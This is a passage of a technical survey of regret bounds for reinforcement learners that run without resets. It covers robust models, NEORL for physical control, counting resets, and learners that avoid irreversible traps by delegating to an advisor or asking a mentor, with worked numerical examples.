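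The regret bound follows from an argument about information. In each round, the expected loss of a posterior sampler is at most a constant times √(D × information gained), where the information concerns which hypothesis is true. A learner that expects to lose much reward therefore also expects to learn much. Since the total information cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, neither can the learner go on losing reward at the same rate. With resets every N steps, the regret is of order

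√(N × D × entropy × (1 − γ)).

For the two priors above, the more confident one reduces this bound by a factor of about 7.

Without resets, each change of plan adds to the regret, as in the later proof, and these additions total about τ/N. Here τ is a similar measure of recovery loss, but averaged over the prior instead of taken for the worst hypothesis. Increasing N reduces this term but increases the other. The best N grows as the cube root of the horizon, and the regret then falls only as the cube root of 1 − γ.

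At γ = 0.9999, the square root of 1 − γ is 0.01 and the cube root is about 0.046. The horizon would have to grow from 10,000 steps to a million to bring the cube root down to 0.01. The cube-root bound shrinks more slowly because its proof treats a whole round as one trial, which puts the factor N under the root. Kosoy's later proof counts prediction errors at every step and so recovers the square root, apart from a logarithm that raises the factor at γ = 0.9999 to 0.030. The later bound also covers random transitions, but it does not improve when the prior is more confident.

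### When no hypothesis is exactly true

Predictions about unvisited states can be wrong when the learner's hypothesis class doesn't contain the true environment. Suppose machine 50 in the factory has a cracked part and always breaks, while the other machines follow the straight line. After testing machines 0 and 100, the learner is confident in a wrong prediction about machine 50. If it then visits machine 50, no hypothesis in its class fits the data. The proofs for posterior sampling also fail, because they treat the true environment as a draw from the prior.

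The simulation lemma shows that even a small model error can greatly reduce reward where the span is large. More data cannot remove the error of the best hypothesis in the class, so regret can grow linearly with T.

Some regret bounds include such a linear term, which depends on the distance between the environment and the class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that this typically requires a model accurate throughout the state space, whereas realistic models tend to fail outside particular regions. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that the class contains the truth, since any exact description of the physical world would be far too large for the agent.

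Appel and Kosoy instead let a model make incomplete predictions. A robust model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions, and the environment may choose any of them in each round, even in response to the learner's past behaviour. In the factory example, such a model could predict how the line behaves everywhere except at machine 50, where it would allow any outcome. They give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it are much harder to predict.

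Each action has a worst expected reward that the model allows, and the benchmark is now the highest of these, called the model's maximin value. Regret over T rounds is T times this value minus the learner's total expected reward. If several models are true, the guarantee holds for each, so the learner can rely on the one with the highest maximin value. But if that model only implies that a lever pays at least 0.7, the guarantee is about 0.7 per round, even if the lever really pays 0.8.

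Appel and Kosoy's algorithm combines an estimate of the environment with a rule for acting on it. The estimate works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who makes money, on average, if the model is true and the market's estimate contradicts it. Another bettor profits when the estimate is too optimistic about rewards. Because total wealth is fixed, no bettor can win forever, which limits both kinds of error.

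The learner then chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that balance reward against information. The "fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient", dec(ε), measures how well this can work. Roughly, it is the loss per round that the learner cannot avoid against models that its actions don't distinguish from its current estimate at tolerance ε. The theorem states that

regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

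where β limits the total inaccuracy of the estimates, α limits their total optimism, and δ is the probability with which these limits may fail. For a class of 1,000 models, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is 14.5 and α is about 5,400. If dec(ε) happened to equal ε, the regret would be at most about 15,000, or 1.5 per cent of the largest possible reward.

For reinforcement learning, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. Here T now counts episodes of H steps, and the total reward of an episode is scaled to about 1. Earlier work achieved regret of order T^(2/3). The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret.

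This result does not cover learning without resets, because it treats each episode as one round and the learner's policy for that episode as its action. A single run that never restarts would count as one round, and the bound is useless for a single round.

One could try to avoid this problem by dividing a continuing run into rounds of H steps and using models that let the environment choose each round's starting state. The benchmark then assumes the worst starting state every time, which lowers it by at most the bias span per round. By a rough calculation, letting H grow like T^(1/5), where T again counts steps, would give a total regret of order T^(4/5) compared with the best gain, which is sublinear but much larger than √T. If the environment contains a trap, a learner that enters it immediately still meets this benchmark, as with E3 and R-max.

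## Physical systems learned in a single run

A robot learning to walk falls many times, and someone has to stand it up after each fall. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, point out that a real robot, unlike a simulated one, cannot be reset at the click of a button. A person normally has to watch the whole learning process and step in, for example when an arm learning to stack blocks knocks one off the table. Engineers can sometimes, but not always, build a workspace that resets itself. Restarting an industrial plant after every failed experiment would cost far more than resetting a robot.

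The bounds for finite MDPs do not apply directly to physical systems, because the state of a physical system is a vector of real numbers, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. If random disturbances act on the system, the chance of reaching any exact state is usually zero, so the diameter is infinite even if the system is easy to control. The damage from a mistake may also be unlimited, because control theory uses costs instead of rewards, and the cost often grows without bound as the system moves away from its target. So instead of a finite diameter, the theorems assume in one form or another that the state does not grow without bound during learning.

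A tank with one state variable shows the danger. Let x be the difference between its temperature and the target, and u the heating or cooling that the learner applies. The next difference is

x′ = ax + u + w,

where w is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cost per step is x². A learner that knows a chooses u = −ax, which leaves only the disturbance and an average cost of 1. A learner whose estimate of a is off by e has an average cost of 1/(1 − e²). An error of 0.1 adds 1 per cent to the cost and an error of 0.5 adds a third, but with an error of 1 or more the average cost is infinite. If a = 1.1 and the learner starts on target and does nothing, the expected cost at step 100 is about 900 million.

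### Linear systems

In a linear system, the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices, x is the current state, u is the input and w is noise. If the cost is quadratic in the state and the input, the best controller is the linear-quadratic regulator, a linear feedback rule u = −Kx that engineers can compute from A and B. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *NEORL*, note that classical work on adaptive control focused on designing controllers and paid little attention to exploration. In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved a regret bound of order √T for learning the regulator from a single run. Cohen, Koren and Mansour reached the same order with an efficient algorithm in 2019.

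The √T comes from a trade-off. If the learner always uses the same feedback rule, its data determine only the combination A − BK, and different pairs of matrices with the same combination can require different controllers. The learner therefore adds random noise of variance v to its inputs, which causes a loss proportional to v at each step. After t steps, the squared error of its estimates is about 1/(vt). As in the tank, the loss from a small error grows with the square of the error, so the imperfect controller adds a loss proportional to 1/(vt). The sum v + 1/(vt) is smallest at v = 1/√t, where it equals 2/√t, and over T steps these losses add up to order √T.

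This calculation assumes that the state stays moderate while the learner collects data. Researchers usually ensure this by giving the learner an initial stabilising controller, which keeps the state from growing but may be far from optimal. For the tank with a = 1.1, any rule u = −kx with k between 0.1 and 2.1 stabilises the state. Such a controller partly replaces a reset, because the learner can return to it when the state gets too large.

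### Optimistic planning with bounded energy

NEORL (Nonepisodic Optimistic RL) is an algorithm for nonlinear systems, where x′ = f(x, u) + w for an unknown function f and Gaussian noise w. The learner knows the cost function. It models f with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every combination z of state and input, including combinations the learner has never tried. A kernel k(z, z′) describes how closely the values of f at two points are related. After one observation at z₁ with noise variance s², the variance at z is

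σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + s²).

With the common kernel exp(−distance²/2) and s² = 0.01, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.10 at the observed point and to 0.48 half a unit away. Three units away it stays at almost exactly 1.

The learner also needs a bound on the model's prediction error. A model is well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error |μ(z) − f(z)| in each state variable is at most βσ(z) at every point and time. Gaussian processes meet this condition if the kernel can represent f and f is not too irregular. The factor β then grows like √Γ_T, where Γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that T observations can reveal about f.

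NEORL repeats three steps.

1. **Plan.** Among all permitted policies and all functions within the error limits, the learner picks the pair with the lowest average cost. This is the optimism of UCRL2, applied to functions instead of transition tables.
2. **Act.** It follows this policy until the accumulated information, the sum of log(1 + σ²(z)/s²) over steps and state variables, exceeds log 2. Each episode lasts at least H₀ steps.
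3. **Update.** It refits the model and plans again from wherever the system is.

Episodes get longer as the model improves. With one state variable, an episode takes about 70 steps when σ is a tenth of the noise and about 7,000 when it is a hundredth. In the conference version, Sukhija and colleagues doubled the length of each episode and obtained a bound of the same order.

The assumption that replaces a finite diameter concerns energy. Every permitted policy must have an energy function V, which grows with the distance of the state from the origin and satisfies

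E[V(x′)] ≤ ρV(x) + κ, with ρ < 1.

The system thus loses a fixed share of its energy at each step and gains at most κ. After t steps, the expected energy is at most ρᵗ times its initial value plus κ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and κ = 1, if a disturbance raises the energy to 1,000, the expected energy falls below 20 within 44 steps.

The energy condition also explains the minimum length H₀. Two policies can have different energy functions, so switching policies can raise the measured energy by some factor, say 4. With ρ = 0.9, the energy then takes 14 steps to fall by more than that factor. If the learner switched at every step, the energy could grow without limit even though each policy is stable on its own.

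Sukhija and colleagues do not consider the assumption restrictive for engineered systems. They prove that if f is uniformly continuous, the inputs are bounded, and one policy satisfies the energy condition, then all other policies satisfy it too, with a larger κ. The learner does not need to know which policy satisfies it first. However, these policies include doing nothing, so the system must be safe even without control. The tank with a = 1.1 does not meet this requirement if heating and cooling are limited to 1. Once the temperature is more than 10 off target, even full power cannot bring it back on average.

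Bounded energy alone does not rule out traps. A ball that can roll into either of two valleys has bounded energy in both but might never leave the worse one. The proof excludes this case using the Gaussian noise, which can carry the system from any state into any region with positive probability. That probability can be tiny, so the proof's bound on the bias can be very large. The bound contains a factor of at least 2^d × e^(R²/s²), where d is the number of state variables and R is the farthest from the origin that the system can land one step after a low-energy state. For two variables and R = 5s, this factor is about 290 billion.

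With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem states that

regret ≤ C Γ_T √T,

where C depends on the starting state, ρ and κ and contains the factor just mentioned. For linear functions, Γ_T grows like the number of state and input variables times log T. For the kernel in the example above, it grows like log T raised to the number of these variables plus one, which is sublinear but large in practice. Even with all constants left out, the bound for the three variables of Mountain Car falls below T only after about 200 billion steps. For a simulated swimmer with 33 variables, it takes about 10¹⁷⁸.

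NEORL did far better than this in experiments. Sukhija and colleagues ran it on seven simulated systems without resets: a pendulum, Mountain Car, a cart with a pole, a two-joint arm called Reacher, the swimmer, a racing car and a soft robotic arm with 58 state variables and 12 inputs. They compared it with three learners that differ only in how they use the model. NEMEAN plans with the mean prediction, NEPETS averages over several plausible models, and NETS uses posterior sampling.

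NEORL reached the optimal average cost on all seven systems, with the lowest regret over ten random seeds. Runs lasted from a few hundred steps for the pendulum to about 20,000 for the swimmer. NEMEAN never learned to control the pendulum optimally and was unstable on Reacher and the cart. Neither NEPETS nor NETS solved Mountain Car, where the car has to find a distant goal before its costs fall.

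The theorem does not cover the algorithm in these experiments, which used episodes of fixed length, planned only a limited number of steps ahead and, except in one pendulum test, replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. To make optimism computable, the planner treated the model's error in each state variable as an extra control. It predicted the next state as μ + βση and chose η between −1 and 1 along with the real input. At each step, the planner therefore has to choose 33 numbers instead of 5 for the swimmer, and 70 instead of 12 for the soft arm.

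Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) avoid the extra controls in *SOMBRL*. Their learner plans with the mean prediction and adds a bonus proportional to σ to the reward. They prove that the resulting value is still optimistic and report sublinear regret without resets as well. A real remote-controlled car learned a parking manoeuvre with this method, but over 20 separate trials rather than in a single run.

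### Sampling from a set of candidate models

NEORL requires every permitted policy to keep the system stable. Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, allow some policies to be unstable as long as the learner soon stops using them. In their simplest setting, the learner has m candidate models, one of which is correct, and a policy for each. It scores model i by its past prediction errors,

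sᵢ = Σ |x′ − fᵢ(x, u)|² / (1 + |(x, u)|²/b²),

where the sum runs over all past steps and the denominator, with a large constant b, limits the influence of extreme states. Every M steps, the learner draws a model with probability proportional to exp(−ηsᵢ) and follows its policy, while adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. This is posterior sampling with extra exploration. The guarantee holds for each environment separately, not just on average over a prior.

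The added noise has to reveal which models are wrong. Muehlebach and colleagues assume that the mean squared difference between each wrong model's predictions and the truth, averaged over M steps and scaled as in the score, is at least Δ times the noise variance. This must hold from any starting state and under any candidate's policy. Control engineers call this condition persistence of excitation. If two models differ only at temperatures the tank almost never reaches, Δ is close to zero and the bound is very large.

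The learner reduces the noise variance roughly in proportion to 1/(Δt). The probability of using a wrong model at step t is then at most M²/(t − M)². For M = 2, this is 0.04 per cent at step 100. The probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner makes only finitely many wrong choices, and the regret after that comes from the noise. Since the variances add up to about log T, the regret is of order

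d_u (log T + log m)/Δ,

where d_u is the number of inputs. Going from 100 candidate models to 10,000 increases log m only from 4.6 to 9.2.

Wrong choices can still cause large regret. Let V now be the correct policy's expected future cost in excess of its long-run average. The proof requires V to be finite in every state, so the correct policy must be able to recover from any state in which a wrong one leaves the system. It also assumes that a wrong policy multiplies V by at most some constant c per step, apart from a term for the noise. The regret bound then contains the factor e^(3cM), so it grows exponentially with the time the learner needs to tell the models apart. With c = 2, the factor is about 160,000 for M = 2 and about 10¹³ for M = 5.

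For an infinite class, the learner uses a finite set of models such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. If this takes m(ε) models, the regret is of order

Tε² + d_u log m(ε)/ε²,

apart from a smaller term in log T. A coarser grid is quicker to search but leaves a larger permanent error. With p unknown parameters, log m(ε) is roughly p log(1/ε), and the best choice of ε gives regret of order √(d_u pT), up to logarithmic factors. Linear systems are a special case, with one parameter for each entry of A and B. The result also covers neural networks, although for a network with a million parameters and one input, the bound per step falls below 1 only after about a million steps, even without constants.

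Muehlebach and colleagues also consider the class of all bounded functions with limited slope, where log m(ε) grows like (1/ε)^d for d state and input variables. They state that regret then grows like T^(d/(d+2)), which is √T for d = 2, but minimising their bound gives T^((d+2)/(d+4)), or T^(2/3) for d = 2. Regret is sublinear either way, but for the swimmer's 33 variables the second exponent is 0.95, so learning would be extremely slow.

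### Counting resets

For many robots, a few resets are acceptable if they become rare. Sukhija and colleagues tested this case on a cart that has to balance a pole, resetting it automatically whenever the pole dropped. All four learners solved the task, and NEORL needed the fewest resets.

Nguyen and Cheng prove a bound on the number of resets. Their learner controls a robot for K episodes of H steps, and each episode starts where the last one ended. If the robot enters a state that requires human help, it receives no more reward in that episode, and a person moves it to a new starting state. The learner does not know in advance which states require a reset. They compare the learner with the best policy that never needs a reset, starting both from the same state in each episode.

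They turn the problem into a game between two players. The price player sets a price λ(s) for a reset in an episode that starts in state s. The policy player then chooses a policy π to maximise

L(π, λ) = expected reward − λ(s) × probability of a reset.

Suppose H = 20 and a robot can either walk carefully for a reward of 1/2 per step or run for a reward of 1 per step and fall at step 15. Running earns 15 and walking earns 10, so walking is better only if the penalty for falling exceeds 5. Rarer falls need larger penalties. If running instead caused a fall only at the last step, with a probability of 1 per cent, it would earn 20 before any penalty, and the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to make walking better.

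Nguyen and Cheng show that one policy π* and one price function λ̂ are optimal for all starting states at once, provided a policy without resets exists from each of them. The price λ̂ + 1 is also optimal. Raising the price by 1 lowers the policy player's payoff by exactly the probability of a reset. If π_k and λ_k are the choices in episode k, the expected number of resets is therefore

Σ [L(π_k, λ̂) − L(π_k, λ̂ + 1)] ≤ Σ [L(π*, λ̂) − L(π_k, λ_k)] + Σ [L(π_k, λ_k) − L(π_k, λ̂ + 1)],

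because no policy does better than π* at the price λ̂. Since π* never causes a reset, its payoff is the same at every price, and the first sum on the right is the policy player's regret in the game. The second sum is the price player's regret. If both grow more slowly than K, so does the number of resets. The same argument with a price of 0 in place of λ̂ + 1 bounds the regret in reward.

To get a rate, Nguyen and Cheng assume a linear MDP, in which transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features. The policy player explores optimistically, and the price player raises the price for starting states similar to those from which it expects resets. With high probability, both the regret and the number of resets are of order

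(B + 1) √(d³H⁴K),

up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the price.

Dividing by K gives (B + 1)√(d³H⁴/K) resets per episode, which goes to zero as K grows. The bound on the total still doubles whenever the number of episodes quadruples. The per-episode bound is also weak at first. For d = 10, H = 20 and B = 6, it falls below one reset per episode only after about 8 billion episodes, and reaches one per ten episodes only after about 800 billion.

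The comparator starts each episode from the learner's current state, so a robot stuck in a bad corner incurs no further regret. Nguyen and Cheng answer that a person would reset the robot, and that every bad state with no way out therefore counts as a reset state.

Both the first starting state and the states reached after a reset must allow a policy without resets. Nguyen and Cheng describe an environment where a wrong action leads to a reset, after which every action leads to another reset. For any algorithm, there is an environment of this kind in which the number of resets grows in proportion to K. The person who helps the robot must therefore be able to return it to a state where it can continue safely, which is impossible if the fall has destroyed it.

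## Irreversible mistakes with a teacher to ask

Unlike a person who resets a robot after a mistake, a teacher can step in before it. Suppose the two-lever machine never restarts once it breaks, so D is infinite, and an engineer who knows the machine well stands next to the learner.

The proof that no learner can have low regret in both worlds relied on the two worlds looking identical until the learner pulls the untested lever. The engineer knows what the lever does, and pulls it at least occasionally if it is harmless but never if it breaks the machine. The learner can therefore find out which world it is in by watching the engineer.

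If the learner asked at every step, the machine would be safe, but the engineer would be doing all the work. A useful theorem has to limit both the regret and the number of questions.

### An advisor who avoids every trap

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy allows the learner to hand over any single step to an advisor. The advisor then chooses the action, and the learner sees both this action and the next state. The theorem assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane", which means that in every state

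- the advisor takes only actions that preserve the highest achievable long-run reward, and so never enters a trap;
- with a probability above ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

An ε-sane advisor has to know what is dangerous but can otherwise choose poorly. Where no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random qualifies, as long as ε is small enough. In the good world, an engineer who pulls the untested lever 10 per cent of the time and the safe one otherwise earns 0.55 per step, while the learner can eventually earn close to 1.

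The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes an environment and how the advisor behaves in it, and the advisor must be ε-sane for that environment. In the machine example, N is 2. Under one hypothesis the lever is harmless and the engineer pulls it 10 per cent of the time, and under the other the lever breaks the machine and the engineer never pulls it.

The algorithm is a variant of PSRL with rounds of m steps.

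1. **Draw.** At the start of a round, the learner draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs. It plans to follow an optimal policy for it, made up of actions that the advisor would take with a probability above ε.
2. **Check.** Before each step, the learner goes through all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take the planned action under even one of them, the learner delegates the step. Otherwise it acts by itself.
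3. **Update.** The learner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it drew, it spends the rest of the round on actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

The check uses only the learner's hypotheses about the advisor. As long as the true hypothesis is still among them, the learner cannot enter a trap, because every action it takes by itself is one the real advisor might take.

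### The machine that never restarts

For a horizon of 100 million steps, Kosoy's formulas give an η of about 0.014 and rounds of about 70 steps. If the learner first draws the bad world, it pulls the safe lever about 70 times. This lever passes the check because the engineer pulls it in both worlds, but the learner gains no information from pulling it.

Eventually the learner draws the good world and plans to pull the untested lever. The check fails, so it delegates to the engineer. If the engineer pulls the untested lever, the learner removes the bad world from its list and from then on pulls that lever without delegating. In the good world this takes about ten delegated steps. If the engineer keeps pulling the safe lever, the good world becomes less likely with each step. After 41 such steps its probability is below η, and the learner settles for the safe lever.

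In the bad world, this learner has no regret. In the good world, there is a 1.3 per cent chance that the engineer pulls the safe lever 41 times in a row. The learner then loses half the reward for the rest of the run, which makes the expected regret about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The bound and its exponent

For any choice of η and m, and once γ is close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that the Bayesian regret is at most a constant C times

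ηN + t̄/m + √((1 − γ)m ln N / η) + (1 − γ)m ln N (1/ε + A) / η²,

where A is the number of actions.

The term ηN covers the chance that the learner discards the true hypothesis, and t̄/m covers changes of plan. For a given environment, let t be the fastest rate at which the best achievable value of any state changes as γ varies between its actual value and 1. A non-fatal mistake then loses at most about (1 − γ)t in value. The average of t over the hypotheses is t̄.

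The square-root term accounts for the reward the learner loses by acting on wrong hypotheses. As in Kosoy's entropy-based bound, the learner gains information from these losses, and its initial uncertainty, here ln N, limits how much information it can gain.

The last term comes from delegation and is bounded by a similar argument. When the learner delegates because its planned action fails the check, the advisor would take that action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis and never under some other one. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, because the learner discards any that fall below it. Watching the advisor therefore yields information of at least order ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). For the machine, the proof gives a bound of about 1,300 delegations on average, although 41 are enough. In the proof, any round in which the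 learner delegates also counts as entirely lost, and the bound gains another factor of 1/η because the learner may rarely draw the true hypothesis.

Longer rounds reduce the cost of changing plans but increase the two terms after it. A smaller η makes it less likely that the learner discards the truth but increases the number of delegations. Kosoy makes η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), and obtains, for every environment on the list,

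regret ≤ C [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t̄ + 1)(1 − γ)]^(1/4).

Over a horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the total loss is of order h^(3/4). The number of delegations grows only as h^(1/4), so it doubles when the horizon is 16 times as long.

Because of the fourth root, the horizon must also grow 16-fold to halve the bound on regret. If we ignore C, the bound falls below 1 and starts to guarantee something when h exceeds N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t̄ + 1). This is about 1,100 steps for the machine, but 55 million with ten hypotheses and everything else unchanged. The bound on regret averaged over the hypotheses contains N² instead of N⁶, and the extra factor of N⁴ comes from covering the worst case. The advisor's skill matters less than the number of hypotheses. If the advisor acts optimally once in a thousand steps instead of once in ten, the required horizon grows 84-fold.

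The quantity t resembles the bias span, but traps do not make it infinite. In the bad world with an average restart time of 1,000 steps, t is about 500, the same as the span. If the machine never restarts, t is at most 1, because a broken machine is worth nothing at any discount factor and its value does not change with γ. Kosoy also relates t to mixing. If the distance from equilibrium under the best policy shrinks like Fλⁿ after n steps, and the process cycles with a period of at most P, then

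t ≤ F(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + P.

With F = 1, λ = 0.99 and P = 1, this is 200.

### Why the learner must know its horizon

Both η and m depend on γ, so each discount factor needs its own version of the algorithm. If every mistake is recoverable, a learner can adjust its settings each time the run doubles in length, as in Continuing PSRL, but it can't do this in an environment with traps.

Suppose the machine has a lamp that lights slightly more often in the bad world than in the good one. In the bad world, an unlucky sequence of observations may lead the learner to discard the true hypothesis and break the machine. With η = 0.014, the chance of this is at most about 1.4 per cent. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, the formula gives η = 0.14, and the chance can be as high as 17 per cent. A learner that started with η = 0.14 and lowered it later could restore a discarded hypothesis, but it couldn't repair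 the machine. The early risk would therefore make its expected loss grow in proportion to the length of the run.

### Copying a mentor in similar states

Kosoy's learner needs a finite list of hypotheses that contains the exact truth about both the environment and the advisor. In the 2026 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of their paper, Plaut and colleagues need no such list and allow infinitely many states. Their learner starts with no knowledge of the environment and only a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

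At each step, the learner may ask the mentor, who then demonstrates the action they would take in the current state. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and the learner never uses rewards. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, each over a separate run of T steps from the same starting state. If the mentor's run leads to heaven and the learner's to hell, the regret is T − 1, so this definition counts irreversible mistakes.

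The learner needs to ask the mentor only once on the original machine. It sees which lever the mentor pulls and pulls that lever from then on. The problem is harder when the learner never sees exactly the same state twice.

Suppose the machine's temperature is a random number between 0 and 100 degrees at each step. The untested lever is harmless up to 50 degrees, but above that, the chance that it breaks the machine rises by 10 percentage points per degree. The mentor uses the untested lever at temperatures up to 50 degrees and the safe lever at higher temperatures. The learner has to work out this rule from examples, and every wrong guess above 50 degrees may destroy the machine.

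Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s and P(s, a) the distribution of the next state after action a. Then, for any two states s and s′,

TV[P(s, π(s)), P(s, π(s′))] ≤ L × |s − s′|,

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the L1 distance. In other words, if the learner does in one state what the mentor would do in another, what happens next changes by at most L times the distance between the two states. For the machine, L is 0.1 per degree. If the learner copies an example from 50 degrees at 51 degrees, it breaks the machine with a probability of 10 per cent, which is exactly the limit.

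The mentor may switch levers abruptly, but only where the choice makes little difference to what happens next. If the untested lever suddenly became fatal at 50 degrees, the local generalization assumption would fail. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a single number for size would be the wrong way to describe the state. They add that without local generalization, a learner cannot avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

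The learner repeats three steps.

1. **Predict.** It predicts the mentor's action by a weighted random vote among the policies in the class.
2. **Compare.** It looks for an earlier state within a distance r where the mentor demonstrated the predicted action. If there is none, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
3. **Act.** Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

At each step, the learner also asks the teacher with probability k/T, even if the state is familiar. It uses these random checks to reduce the weights of policies that gave the wrong answer. If n numbers describe a state, the settings are r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). We can treat the machine's "broken" state as a point far off the temperature scale, so n = 1. In a run of 100 million steps, r is 0.0001 degrees and k is one million.

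### From predicting actions to earning reward

The proof starts with pure prediction and reaches reward through three reductions. Each reduction turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

In the easiest problem, the learner only predicts the mentor's action and is told the right answer after every step. The number of mistakes it makes depends on how rich the class of policies is. The Littlestone dimension measures this richness as the number of mistakes an opponent can force on any learner by picking the states one by one, even if some policy in the class is always right. For rules of the form "pull the untested lever if the temperature is at most c degrees", the dimension is infinite, because the opponent can keep picking a temperature between the highest known "yes" and the lowest known "no".

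The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. For these threshold rules it is 1, since no rule outputs "no" at 20 degrees and "yes" at 30. A finite VC dimension d is enough if the states are not too concentrated. The theorem requires that no set of states ever be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. The number of mistakes is then of order d ln T + 1/σ. For the machine, d is 1 and σ is 1/2.

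**Rare answers.** The first reduction reveals the answer only at the random checks. The learner corrects itself less often, so the number of mistakes rises to the order of

(T/k)(d ln k + 1/σ).

Leaving out constants, this is about 1,600 for the machine.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) defines the payoff of each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step. This makes mistakes dangerous, but the learner acts on a prediction only if the mentor demonstrated the same action within a distance r, so each wrong action adds at most Lr to the risk. For the machine, that is one in 100,000, and all 1,600 wrong actions together add at most 1.6 per cent. In general, the extra risk over the whole run is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor, and goes to zero as T grows.

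**Reward.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. If the learner and the mentor start in the same state, they visit the same states until one of the learner's actions has a consequence that the mentor's would not have had. By the previous step, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1.6 per cent. If it does, the learner may lose all of its reward, which is at most T. The learner also earns less directly on its 1,600 wrong actions, so its regret is at most about 1.6 million out of 100 million.

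The last reduction requires a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of catastrophe at once, because the learner isn't told which states are bad. The guarantee holds because the learner never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same way under every definition.

Altogether, Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret is of order

L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d ln T + 1/σ)

and the number of questions of order

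T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d + 1/σ + wⁿ),

where w is the distance between the two farthest states the learner visits. The bounds also hold without the condition on σ if d is the Littlestone dimension, in which case the 1/σ terms drop out. For the machine, the learner makes about a million random checks and asks at most about a million questions about unfamiliar temperatures, so it asks in about 2 per cent of all steps.

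The bound's weakness is its dependence on n. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4, but for n = 10 it is 21/22, and the factor T^(−1/22) in the regret per step falls to a tenth only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues describe such bounds as barely sublinear. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces where every error is recoverable. The slow rate therefore comes from the need to explore a large space, and traps do not worsen the exponent when there is a mentor.

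The learner must also measure distances between states perfectly, at least to the nearest relevant example. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The vote among policies also takes a lot of computation. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole state space by asking.

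### Discount factor or number of steps

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to prove regret bounds on reward in environments with traps. One is by Kosoy and the other is by Maillard and colleagues (2019).

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, describes a method by Maillard and colleagues in which the learner gets help through rollouts, which are sample runs that start in its current state. The method's regret bound contains a parameter γ*, unrelated to the discount factor, whose value depends on the environment. Plaut and colleagues object that the bound can therefore be linear in T, in which case it guarantees nothing. Their own bound is the same for all environments that satisfy their assumptions.

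They object that Kosoy's theorem covers only finitely many states and hypotheses, and that updating a Bayesian posterior is intractable without such strong assumptions. They also write that the regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but that number does not appear in the formula in Kosoy's theorem as stated. The formula does include the number of hypotheses, N, which can grow much faster. For 30 machines, each of which may be good or bad, there are about a billion hypotheses, and the factor N⁶ alone raises the required horizon above 10⁵⁴ steps.

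Kosoy's theorem bounds regret over time for runs of random length, because discounting by γ is equivalent to a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, as with the random rounds of Continuing PSRL. If the average length is h, the expected total loss is of order h^(3/4), the same exponent that Plaut and colleagues obtain for n = 1. An earlier version of the paper objected that Kosoy's result is not a no-regret guarantee, because it concerns the limit in which γ approaches 1 and gives no bound on regret over time. The published version is fairer, noting only that "no-regret" has a different meaning in Kosoy's setting.

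Kosoy explains the choice of limit in the paper's introduction, where learning an environment means having regret that grows more slowly than the planning horizon. Nobody could observe this with a fixed discount factor. At γ = 0.99, for example, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight. A learner that needs those steps to find out how the environment works loses a fixed share of the achievable reward, and running it for longer does not reduce that share unless the horizon also grows.

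The objection has some merit for steps after the horizon. Only about 1 in 22,000 runs lasts at least ten times the average length, so Kosoy's bound hardly restricts what the learner does that late. But the theorem of Plaut and colleagues doesn't restrict anything after step T either.

Plaut and colleagues state that their learner would not need to be given T if it restarted with a doubled horizon from time to time. This seems wrong for environments with traps, for the same reason as in Kosoy's case. If the learner has taken a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe by step one million, that risk remains however long the run becomes, and the resulting regret grows in proportion to T. Elsewhere, they say that choosing the settings as a function of T is the key to making the total risk go to zero. Unless a learner takes no risk, it needs to be given a rough value of T.

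### When the teacher errs or knows too little

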